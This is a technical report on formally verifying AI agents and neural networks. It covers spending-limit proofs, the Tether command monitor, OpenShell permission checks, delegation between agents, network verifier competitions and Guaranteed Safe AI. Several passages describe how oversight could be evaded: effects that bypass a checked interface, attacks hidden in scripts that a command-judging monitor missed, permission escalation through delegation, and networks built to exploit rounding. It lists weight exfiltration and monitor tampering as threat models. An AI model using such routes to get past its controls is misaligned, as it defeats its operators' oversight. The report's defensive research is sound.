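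This is a form of refinement that compares events as well as states. Suppose a programmer sends the bank the number 3,000, meaning cents, but the bank reads it as euros. The software adds 30 euros to its recorded total, which stays within the limit, so a proof about that total alone would succeed. But the event is a transfer of 3,000 euros, which matches no permitted abstract step, so the containment proof fails as long as the concrete model correctly describes how the bank reads the number.

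By the theorem, if the abstract model satisfies its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and R1, R2 and R3 hold, then the concrete model satisfies its own policy at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof matches any run of the concrete model with an abstract run that has exactly the same actions. By R1, the concrete run starts in a state that matches the abstract starting state. By R2, the abstract model has a step that matches the first concrete step and ends in a matching state, so R2 applies again to the second step, and so on. By the first premise, every step of the abstract run satisfies the abstract policy, and R3 carries this result over to each concrete step.

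This argument holds however the model chooses its actions, whether it uses the whole history of the run or picks at random, because each run still contains a definite sequence of actions. The framework does need a defined response to every action in every state, so the table includes a refusal for a request that doesn't exist.

The trusted base still includes the policy, the two relations, the code that turns text into typed actions, the verifier and the compiler, but not the model, its training or its prompts. An error in the code that turns the model's text into actions can cause a wrong payment, but not one above the limit, because the limit check runs after that code.

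### A verified agent framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow developer describes an agent as a graph of small tasks, and the result of each task determines which runs next. They verified the loop that runs the tasks, using an interface with four types of action, and compiled the verified Dafny code to Python. They know of no earlier deductive verification of an agentic framework.

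They proved three invariants:

- Every file path the agent reads is in a chosen workspace folder.
- Every tool the agent calls is on a list of permitted tools.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set maximum.

The formal version of the first invariant compares text, so a path counts as inside the folder if it begins with the folder's name. The proof doesn't model the file system, which determines whether such a path leads to a file in the folder.

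Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications, models and proofs in an automated process. When Claude wrote the safety properties, it saw a description of the interface and a template but not the code, so it could not present the code's existing behavior as a requirement. Each specification then had to pass three tests: it had to be valid Dafny, and its proof had to fail both when software removed most of the invariant and when a language model introduced a plausible error.

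The process ran on two example agents, with and without the restriction, for a total of four runs. Dafny confirmed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The checks are fast partly because the interface is small. Moon and Varshney expect frameworks with wider interfaces to need more proof cases, and have not yet tried the method on a large framework such as LangChain.

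One of the four runs produced a property that was vacuously true. The agent in that run answers questions by looking up documents, and may read only documents on a list. The template had a field for permitted tools but none for permitted documents. With the restriction in place, Claude treated reading a document as a tool call, so Dafny did check that each document was on the list, although under the wrong name. Without the restriction, Claude left the record of tool calls empty because the code showed that the tool fields didn't apply. "Every tool called is on the list" was then true because the record contained no calls, and no other property covered the documents.

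Both versions passed all three tests, which covered the central part of the proof but not each safety property separately. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that every safety property applies to something in at least one reachable state.

### Effects outside the interface

The theorem is about modelled events. It applies to the deployed agent only under complete mediation, meaning that every effect the agent can have passes through the checked interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. Suppose the agent also has a web browser logged in to a shop that has stored the user's card. A purchase there would bypass the payment software, whose total would stay at zero. The proof would still be valid, but the user could lose more than 100 euros.

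Dafny can't establish complete mediation, which depends on everything around the verified program. Builders usually run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Moon and Varshney recommend sandboxes as a second layer, but note that engineers audit common ones without proving them correct. A flaw called Copy Fail, which lets a program gain higher privileges, was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026.

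Builders can also withhold the means to act, such as credentials, from the agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, keeps the real credentials for outside services out of the agent's environment, and a supervisor inserts them only after a request has passed its checks. If only the payment software holds the bank credentials and no shop has the user's card, the builder has a much stronger case that every payment goes through the check.

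Complete mediation is of little use if the interface is too broad. Suppose the builder adds a fourth action, run(command), which lets the agent run any command on a computer. Every action still passes through the interface, but a single command can read files, send messages or start other programs. Similarly, if PocketFlow's list of permitted tools includes a command line, the invariant about tools remains true but rules out very little. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that the strength of a guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designer chooses. A narrow interface suits a payment agent, but a programming agent can hardly work without a command line.

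### Checking what a command does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each of an agent's commands in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests. The system uses these records to work out a sequence of simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file to this site", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them all, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

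Like Flowsh, Tether labels data by sensitivity, so it can treat two identical commands differently. If an agent uploads a status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. Tether cannot determine exactly which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them.

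The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven invariants about it. They hold for any initial labels and any sequence of the simpler actions. For example:

- If the agent starts without secret data, data with the label "secret" never enters the text that the model works from.
- After the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it can't gain higher privileges.
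- No data reaches a blocked website.

The monitor runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so the policy it enforces is the one that was proved. The proofs don't cover the step that translates operating-system records into simpler actions, where a missed action could hide a violation. Sistla and colleagues tested that step with randomly generated file operations whose correct interpretation they already knew. They also had a language model attack the system. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the errors the attacks exposed.

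A further test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of agents doing software and system administration work. Among the runs whose actions Tether can model, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file when the task didn't call for it. In another 17, the agent had run a command such as a search of the whole disk, which opened secret files even if the agent had no use for their contents.

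The comparison system was Auto Mode, a monitor for the programming agent Claude Code that used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge each command. It caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When its instructions included Tether's policy, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks, 89.2%. Both versions missed attacks hidden inside scripts because they judged the command line rather than the command's effects.

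The comparison favours Tether because it excludes the runs that Tether can't model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The seven invariants don't depend on the benchmarks, but they guarantee only what the labels and rules express.

### Boundary properties and content properties

Moon and Varshney limit their method to what this report calls boundary properties, such as the spending limit. These concern the actions that leave a system, the arguments of those actions, and recorded state. Content properties, such as truthfulness, depend on what an output means. A proof about the payment software therefore cannot show that the agent's emails are true.

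A permitted action can also do harm because of a fact missing from the software's data. Suppose the user approves a hotel after seeing a convincing fake website, and the agent pays it 60 euros. The agent has paid a fraudster without breaking any rule, because the payment is within the limit and the payee is approved.

Many requirements have a part that software can enforce at the boundary and another part that it can't:

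| Requirement | Enforceable at the boundary | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Never sends private data out | No connection to unapproved sites, and no upload of files with a "secret" label | What the agent writes to approved sites, and private data that nobody labelled |
| Never manipulates anyone | Limits on whom the agent contacts and how often | Whether a message is manipulative |
| Never sends a harmful email | Emails only to approved addresses | A threat or a false accusation sent to an approved address |
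| Never pays a fraudster | Payments only to approved accounts that the bank has not flagged | Fraudsters whom nobody has reported |
| Never commits the user to more than 100 euros | A limit on settled payments | A room that the agent books by email and the user must pay for on arrival |

A builder can sometimes shorten the last column by narrowing the interface. If the agent fills in a form with the hotel, the dates and the number of guests, ordinary code can write the email in fixed wording. This prevents the agent from threatening the hotel, but also from asking about anything the form doesn't cover, such as whether the hotel accepts dogs.

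How much this leaves out depends on the agent's task. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required interpreting content, which they say no formal monitor can do. For instance, an agent might put malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Another 36.3% of runs in the first benchmark and 71.5% in the second involved databases or background programs. Tether can block these outright but can't yet follow what happens inside them.

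Moon and Varshney argue that the most serious failures people fear from advanced AI require boundary actions. Their examples include copying a model's weights to an outside server, making irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems. Their argument is convincing when the agent has to act through software, but less so when a person can act for it, because an agent that can't transfer money may still persuade the user to do so. Moon and Varshney exclude persuasion from their guarantee and recommend using other methods alongside it.

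### When the permissions change

A policy that suits an agent at the start of a long task may not suit it later. In OpenShell, the system can propose new permissions while an agent works. A reviewer sees which program would get access, to which address and for what kind of request, such as uploading files to the documentation folder of one code repository. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* tells developers to approve a proposal only if the rule matches the access they intend to grant.

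Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, explains how an SMT solver can check permission changes. The operator first sets a boundary *B*, the largest set of requests they are willing to allow. Let *P* be the set of requests that the new permissions would allow. The solver looks for a request that is in *P* but not in *B*. If there is none, the change stays within the boundary. Otherwise, the reviewer gets an example of a request that the change would wrongly allow. A builder could use this check to approve changes within the boundary automatically and send only the others to a person.

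Sistla and colleagues point out that this check considers one action at a time, so it can't enforce a limit on total spending. OpenShell may eventually support temporal policies, which are rules that depend on earlier actions. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, says OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because it could later allow such policies. Another reason is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning some procedure always finishes with a correct answer.

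### When agents delegate to other agents

In October 2025, Allegrini and colleagues published 30 temporal properties: 16 for the host agent, which splits up the task, and 14 for the stages of each subtask. For example, the host may call an outside agent only after that agent has passed validation, and a subtask may start only when the subtasks it depends on are complete.

These properties are requirements for builders to check, not results about an existing system. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation component works correctly and leave deriving models from real code and looking for violations to future work.

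They also describe a risk that the validation rule doesn't cover. An agent without access to a sensitive tool may delegate a harmless-sounding task to an agent that has access. This satisfies the rule if the second agent has passed validation, and none of the 30 properties compares the two agents' permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft architecture without experimental results, addresses this risk by requiring that delegated authority never exceed the delegator's own.

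For payments, it isn't enough to require that an agent give others no more authority than it has. If an agent with a limit of 100 euros gives the same limit to each of two others, neither has more authority than the first, but together they can spend more than 100 euros. Two copies of one agent can overspend in the same way.

The four designs differ in how much they prove and how much they assume:

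| Design | What is proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney's version of PocketFlow | Three invariants, for every sequence of typed actions | Every effect passes through the interface, and the running program behaves like its model |
| Tether | Seven invariants of a 24-rule policy, for every sequence of simpler actions | Tether interprets each command's effects correctly, and the operating system, sandbox and network filter work |
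| OpenShell's prover | New permissions allow no single request outside the operator's boundary | OpenShell enforces the permissions as modelled |
| Allegrini and colleagues' properties | Nothing yet about a running system | The validation component is correct |

### Replacing the model

The proofs for PocketFlow and Tether cover any sequence of actions, so they remain valid if the builder replaces the language model. OpenShell's check doesn't involve the model either. This is useful because developers release new models often, and a test of one model may not predict how the next will behave.

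The builder does need a new proof when the interface changes, for example to allow payment by instalments.

A new model can also change the risk from permitted actions. It can't exceed the 100-euro limit, but it may write more persuasive emails to approved addresses than the old one. The builder still has to test each new model for harms that the boundary properties don't cover.

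## What can be shown about a neural network itself

Proofs that do not depend on the model's behaviour, like those for PocketFlow and Tether, work when ordinary code can detect and block a bad action, but not when a learned component supplies the information the code relies on. If a neural network wrongly classifies a blocked road as clear, software that brakes only for reported obstacles will drive on, and the car's commands will not reveal the error. A guarantee about such a car must therefore rest partly on facts about the network.

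A trained network is a fixed calculation that turns an input into an output using multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. The most common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Engineers can therefore try to prove statements about a network, as they would about any other program.

An input-output property requires that for every input in a given region, the output is in a permitted set. The best-known example is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. For a photograph *x*₀ and a permitted change ε, the property is:

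class(*x*) = class(*x*₀) for every *x* in which no colour value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε

Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move by one step. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the picture has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ neighbours, far too many to test.

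### Bounding a network with two units

For example, a network takes one number *x* between 0 and 1 and has two units, *a* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and *b* = ReLU(0.5 − *x*). Its output, *y* = *a* + *b*, is the distance between *x* and 0.5, so *y* is never more than 0.5. An engineer might want to prove that *y* ≤ 0.6.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 0.5, so their sum is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The method doesn't track that both units depend on the same *x*, so it includes the impossible case where both are 0.5.

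If the engineer splits the input range at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the proof succeeds:

| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | At most 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | At most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | At most 0.5 |

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the claim. Otherwise it splits the region and tries again on each part. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether the number going into a ReLU is positive or negative.

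A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter, and it can tighten them by passing on linear functions of *x* instead of plain ranges. For *z* between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 0.25, the line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives *a* ≤ *x*/2 and *b* ≤ 0.5 − *x*/2. When the verifier adds these, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 0.5, with no splitting. But the line is exact only at the ends. At *z* = 0 it gives 0.25, while ReLU gives 0, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

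Verifiers also look for counterexamples. If the claim were *y* ≤ 0.4, the input *x* = 0 would refute it, and anyone could confirm this by running the network once. A proof is much harder to confirm. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds without splitting are sound in principle, but they aren't complete, because they fail to prove the true claim *y* ≤ 0.6.

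### Why the cost grows

A ReLU unit is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative somewhere in the region. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases to check, so 20 can produce about a million cases and 300 about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds settle many cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A larger ε makes checking harder because more units become unstable and every bound becomes looser.

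Splitting the input ranges works well only if there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture gives about 10⁹²⁵.

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) measured what makes verification problems hard by comparing each problem's interval bound with the smallest safety margin they could find by sampling inputs. In 16 problems from a well-known handwritten-digit set, the interval bound was off by at least 200,000 times that margin. A verifier that starts from such a bound has to recover almost all the precision by other means.

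One group of their test problems resembles the two-unit network. It contains pairs of units in which at least one unit is always active, although either can be inactive by itself. A verifier that treats the units independently has to allow for both being zero, so it can't rule out a wrong classification. With ten minutes for each problem, the verifier PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT proved 6 and Marabou proved 2.

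### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. They applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. These networks are well suited to formal proof because their inputs have a clear meaning, so an engineer can write "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise that all is clear" as a condition on a few numbers.

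The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. The networks satisfy the property in 139 cases and violate it in 47.

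Across the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The 94% therefore measures how often the tool reached an answer, not how often a network was safe. Its results varied widely between groups of problems:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
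| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those for transformers less than a thousandth as large. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain attention layers, which multiply computed values together and are harder to bound than ReLU. The two sets of problems aren't fully comparable, though. Some VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel change, while the transformer set left out easy problems. The transformers had also been shrunk to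 two or three layers to make verification feasible.

The traffic-sign results are a warning to anyone hoping to certify a car's vision this way. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Other designs might do better, since these networks mostly use weights of only +1 and −1, which suits small computers.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition was trained to classify small photographs into ten classes and to resist changes of up to 2/255. It classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust on 66.0%. A network with the same architecture, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and was proved correct and robust on 35.5%.

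The sentence classifiers come closest to language in the competition. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The proof covers a box of such lists around a sentence and some rewordings of it. It applies only to the small network, so it doesn't show that the list for a new rewording will be inside the box.

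Large language models are far beyond these methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* reports that verifying such models directly raises severe problems of scale and specification. Troxell and colleagues tested attention only as single modules with a short calculation attached. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved all 35 of these problems, while Marabou and nnenum couldn't process any.

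### When the verifier is wrong

A network verifier is a complicated program and part of the trusted base. The competition organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with the programming agent Claude Code.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, a valid counterexample settles it, so a false proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. This affects the transformer results. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner's 123. That may be a real advance. But the designers had already removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and no tool found any others, so a program that always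 answered "proved" would have received the same score.

Troxell and colleagues avoided this difficulty by constructing networks for which they could calculate the right answer. Several verifiers reported robust networks as not robust, often because of rounding when the permitted change was just below the true limit. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, a popular verifier reported false proofs of robustness. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

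Rounding also means that a proven property may not hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. A calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 as 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000, but it computes 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 as 1. Computers keep more digits, but the order of operations can still change their results, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

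Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can invalidate a proof. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One recognised 98% of handwritten digits at one precision and almost none at another. Every verifier they tested missed some of these hidden behaviours. They designed these networks to be malicious, and rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output very little. But an assessor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier can't assume that rounding will have so little effect.

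A certificate for a network should therefore specify the hardware, number format and software library as well as the weights. Szász and colleagues think a sound check of a deployed network is feasible if its calculations always run in the same known order and the verifier follows that order exactly. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to make verifiers output proofs. A small separate program could check these proofs, much as Rocq's kernel checks proofs about ordinary code, so a bug in the verifier would matter less.

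### No definition of a pedestrian

Even with a perfect verifier, an engineer could not prove that a pedestrian detector is right without a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write one, because it would have to describe precisely, in terms of pixels, cases such as a person behind a parked van, a child in a costume and a cyclist pushing a bicycle. If anyone had such a formula, they could run it in place of the network. Salay and Czarnecki raised the same difficulty for the car industry's safety standard, and it would remain even if ordinary code replaced the network.

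Local robustness can be checked without formally defining what makes a label correct. A person labels some sample images, and the verifier checks that the network's answer stays the same for images close to each sample. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers this kind of check.

Robustness leaves out most of what a driver cares about. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, so robustness is useful only around samples that the network classifies correctly. The proof also doesn't apply to a street unlike any of the samples. Even on a familiar street, fog, a shadow or a step to the left can change thousands of pixels by much more than 1/255, though the scene would look almost the same to a person.

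Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. In one group of competition problems, the camera moves or turns in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in half a millionth of a second.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In the competition's version, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier checks that another network estimates the distance from the picture roughly correctly for every generator input in a small range. This property is about distance, which matters for driving, and has only five inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so the assumption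 that they resemble what a real camera would record becomes part of the trusted base.

### Proving a property of the vehicle

A safety property of a car can be easier to state than a property of its vision. "The distance to every obstacle stays above zero" doesn't have to be defined in terms of pixels, but whether it holds depends on the brakes, the road and the speed as well as the network. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, distinguishes open-loop verification, which examines a network in isolation, from closed-loop verification, which examines the network together with its surroundings. Only closed-loop verification can establish that the car doesn't collide with anything.

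One method follows the system forward in time. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds the network's commands for all of them. It then uses equations of motion to work out where the car could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats this from there. Each round adds some overestimate, which in practice, according to Mitsch, limits the guarantees to a few seconds at most, so they cover very little of a flight that lasts several hours. The tools also contain a lot of code that has to be correct.

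Mitsch proposes using a theorem prover to show that any controller that obeys certain limits keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely. A network verifier then shows that this particular network obeys those limits.

The limits can come from Fulton and Platzer's rule for a car approaching a fixed obstacle. Suppose a small network controls the car. Ten times a second, it receives the speed *v* and the distance *d* and chooses an acceleration. It must brake fully whenever accelerating for another tenth of a second would leave too little room to stop. A car that follows this rule and starts with enough room to stop can be proved never to hit the obstacle, however long it drives. The proof's inductive invariant is that the car can still stop in time.

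The remaining condition is an input-output property of the network: "for every *v* and *d* where the distance is too short, the output is full braking". The network has two inputs, so this problem resembles the ACAS Xu problems much more than the image problems. Most network verifiers accept only straight-line conditions, but the boundary here is a curve because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Mitsch describes an extra step to handle this. If the verifier finds speeds and distances at which the network fails to brake, developers can retrain the network, or a runtime monitor can take over in that region.

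The competition included a related type of problem in which a network learns the invariant itself. The network marks some states of a machine as safe, and the verifier checks that every marked state satisfies the safety rule and that every move from a marked state leads to a marked state. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving half and refuting half. The machines had only two to six state variables.

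Like the drone's monitor, these proofs depend on a correct physical model and correct measurements. If a camera and a neural network supply the distance, the proofs again depend on perception, but the designers need only a limit on the error, such as "the estimate is never more than 2 metres too long". The controller can then brake 2 metres earlier. Such a limit is more manageable than a definition of a pedestrian for every possible image.

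*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing down such limits and the conditions under which they apply, and having the vision component report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. Somebody still has to show that the error stays within 2 metres. There is no formula for the true distance in an arbitrary image, so they have to compare the network's estimates with measured distances in a sample of real scenes.

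### What a sample can show

If a network's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If the network passes every test, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 47,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a system that takes a million actions a day could still fail 100 times a day. An agent that fails on one step in 10,000 has a nearly 10% chance of failing at least once in a 1,000-step task.

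The tests must be independent. A car's camera may record 30,000 pictures in about 17 minutes, but if the sun is low throughout, they are closer to one test of driving in low sun than to 30,000 independent tests.

The bound also applies only if the mix of inputs is the same as in the tests. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of requests in a particular language, and only one test request in 1,000 uses that language. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, and the agent has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If the company starts selling the agent in a country where half of all requests use that language, the failure rate there rises to one in 200. At a million requests a day, that is 5,000 failures a day.

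The bound fails even more completely against attackers because they choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, somebody who can try 100,000 requests will probably find several that make the system fail. Testers can hire their own attackers, but the result measures how those attackers performed in the time they had. A later attacker may be more skilled or have better tools.

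### Probability bounds for language models

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by what they cover. An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every possible case. They argue that no method applied to a language model itself provides a universal guarantee about an agent. Network verifiers can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, but only if an engineer can describe the region and the network is small or simple enough. For language models, researchers have mostly aimed for distributional guarantees, and Moon and Varshney describe three systems with that aim.

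BEAVER computes firm bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a constraint. The constraint can be a safety property of the text, such as keeping to a required format or never revealing personal information.

Such bounds are possible because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose that, for one prompt, 2% of the probability goes to openings that already break the rule, 90% to complete answers that obey it, and 8% to openings that could still go either way. The chance of a violation is then between 2% and 10%. Extending the undecided openings narrows the range. The range has no sampling error, but it applies only to that prompt.

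C3LLM estimates the risk of harmful answers in multi-turn conversations. It uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which extend the 3/*n* calculation to any number of failures. Moon and Varshney note that it reveals failure rates that single-question tests miss. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request or approach it in stages, so a low failure rate for single questions doesn't imply a low rate for whole conversations.

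Lumos is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and running statistical checks on it. One application is checking the safety of models that interpret images of driving scenes. Because the distribution is written as a program, an assessor can read which situations the builder included, repeat the test, and object if, say, no scene takes place at night. Real prompts may still follow a different distribution.

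A standard could use such bounds where no formula for correct behaviour exists. It would have to specify the distribution, the confidence level, the version of the model, and a date or event after which the builder must test again. It should also specify whether failures are counted per answer, per conversation or per day, because the same model can have very different failure rates under each.

### New weights, new proof

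A proof about a network covers only the weights that were checked. Suppose developers retrain the two-unit network and the second unit becomes *b* = ReLU(0.7 − *x*). At *x* = 0, the output is now 0.7, so the proved claim that *y* ≤ 0.6 no longer holds, although only one number changed. Developers also often round the weights after training to make a network faster, which produces a different network. Some verifiers, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, can cover small changes to the weights, which may be enough for rounding but not for retraining.

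Statistical evidence also becomes outdated, because the 30,000 tests were run on the old network and the new one may have lost an ability the old one had. Rerunning a verifier on a small controller may take only minutes, while collecting 30,000 independent scenes with measured distances could take months.

Mitsch's proposed division of the work reduces what the builder has to repeat after retraining. The theorem about the car and its brakes doesn't depend on the weights, so it still holds. The builder has to repeat only the check that the new controller brakes when it should and, if the vision network has changed, the measurements of that network's errors.

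## The dispute over guarantees about effects in the world

A proved spending limit doesn't stop the payment agent from paying a fraudster. Some researchers think proofs could go further and bound the harm that an advanced AI system does in the world. A power company could then let an AI run part of the grid based on a proof about blackouts, not just a proof about which commands the AI can send.

### A bound on harm

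In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call this approach Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, with either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements, whether or not they are safety properties in the formal sense.

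Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | How common fake shops are, and how often the agent's check misses one |
| Safety specification | Rules in plain language that an AI interprets | A formal definition of a broad kind of harm | "At most 1 purchase in 10,000 goes to a fake shop" |
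| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A calculation that combines the two rates |

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to develop this approach. In its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple asks for a guarantee of this form:

P(the trajectory is unsafe in *C*) ≤ *p*, for every environment *C* in *I*

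A trajectory is like a trace, but it also includes what happens around the AI. *I* is a family of plausible environments. Suppose that at most 1% of shops are fake, that the agent picks shops at random, and that its check misses at most 0.5% of the fake ones. Each combination of rates within those limits is one environment. In the worst of them, the chance that a purchase goes to a fake shop is 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 20,000, so the agent meets the specification in the table. Nobody has to estimate how likely each environment is. A test on sampled purchases covers only one mix of shops.

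Dalrymple also gives a sample specification about harm to people, which requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. An AI that does nothing meets this trivially, so the thesis also calls for specifications for task success.

A "gatekeeper" would use all three parts. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Another AI would search for a proof that a particular system meets the bound, and a simple, verified program would check the proof. The operator would deploy the system only if the proof passed this check.

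Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. In their proposal, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof that it is safe. Chips, drones and laboratory machines would operate only if given such a proof. A terrorist trying to release an engineered virus would then be blocked at every stage, from designing the virus to making its DNA and spreading it by drone.

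Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm, model the world accurately enough, or find the proofs. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critiques she considers most substantive are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

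### Specifying harm

To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a builder would need a definition of harm and a way to predict the effects of each piece of advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties. They also warn against measuring something easier in place of harm, because a system that is good at planning may satisfy the measure while doing harm. Dickson gives misinformation as an example. A genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context, and a chatbot's builder can't know where a user will post its answers.

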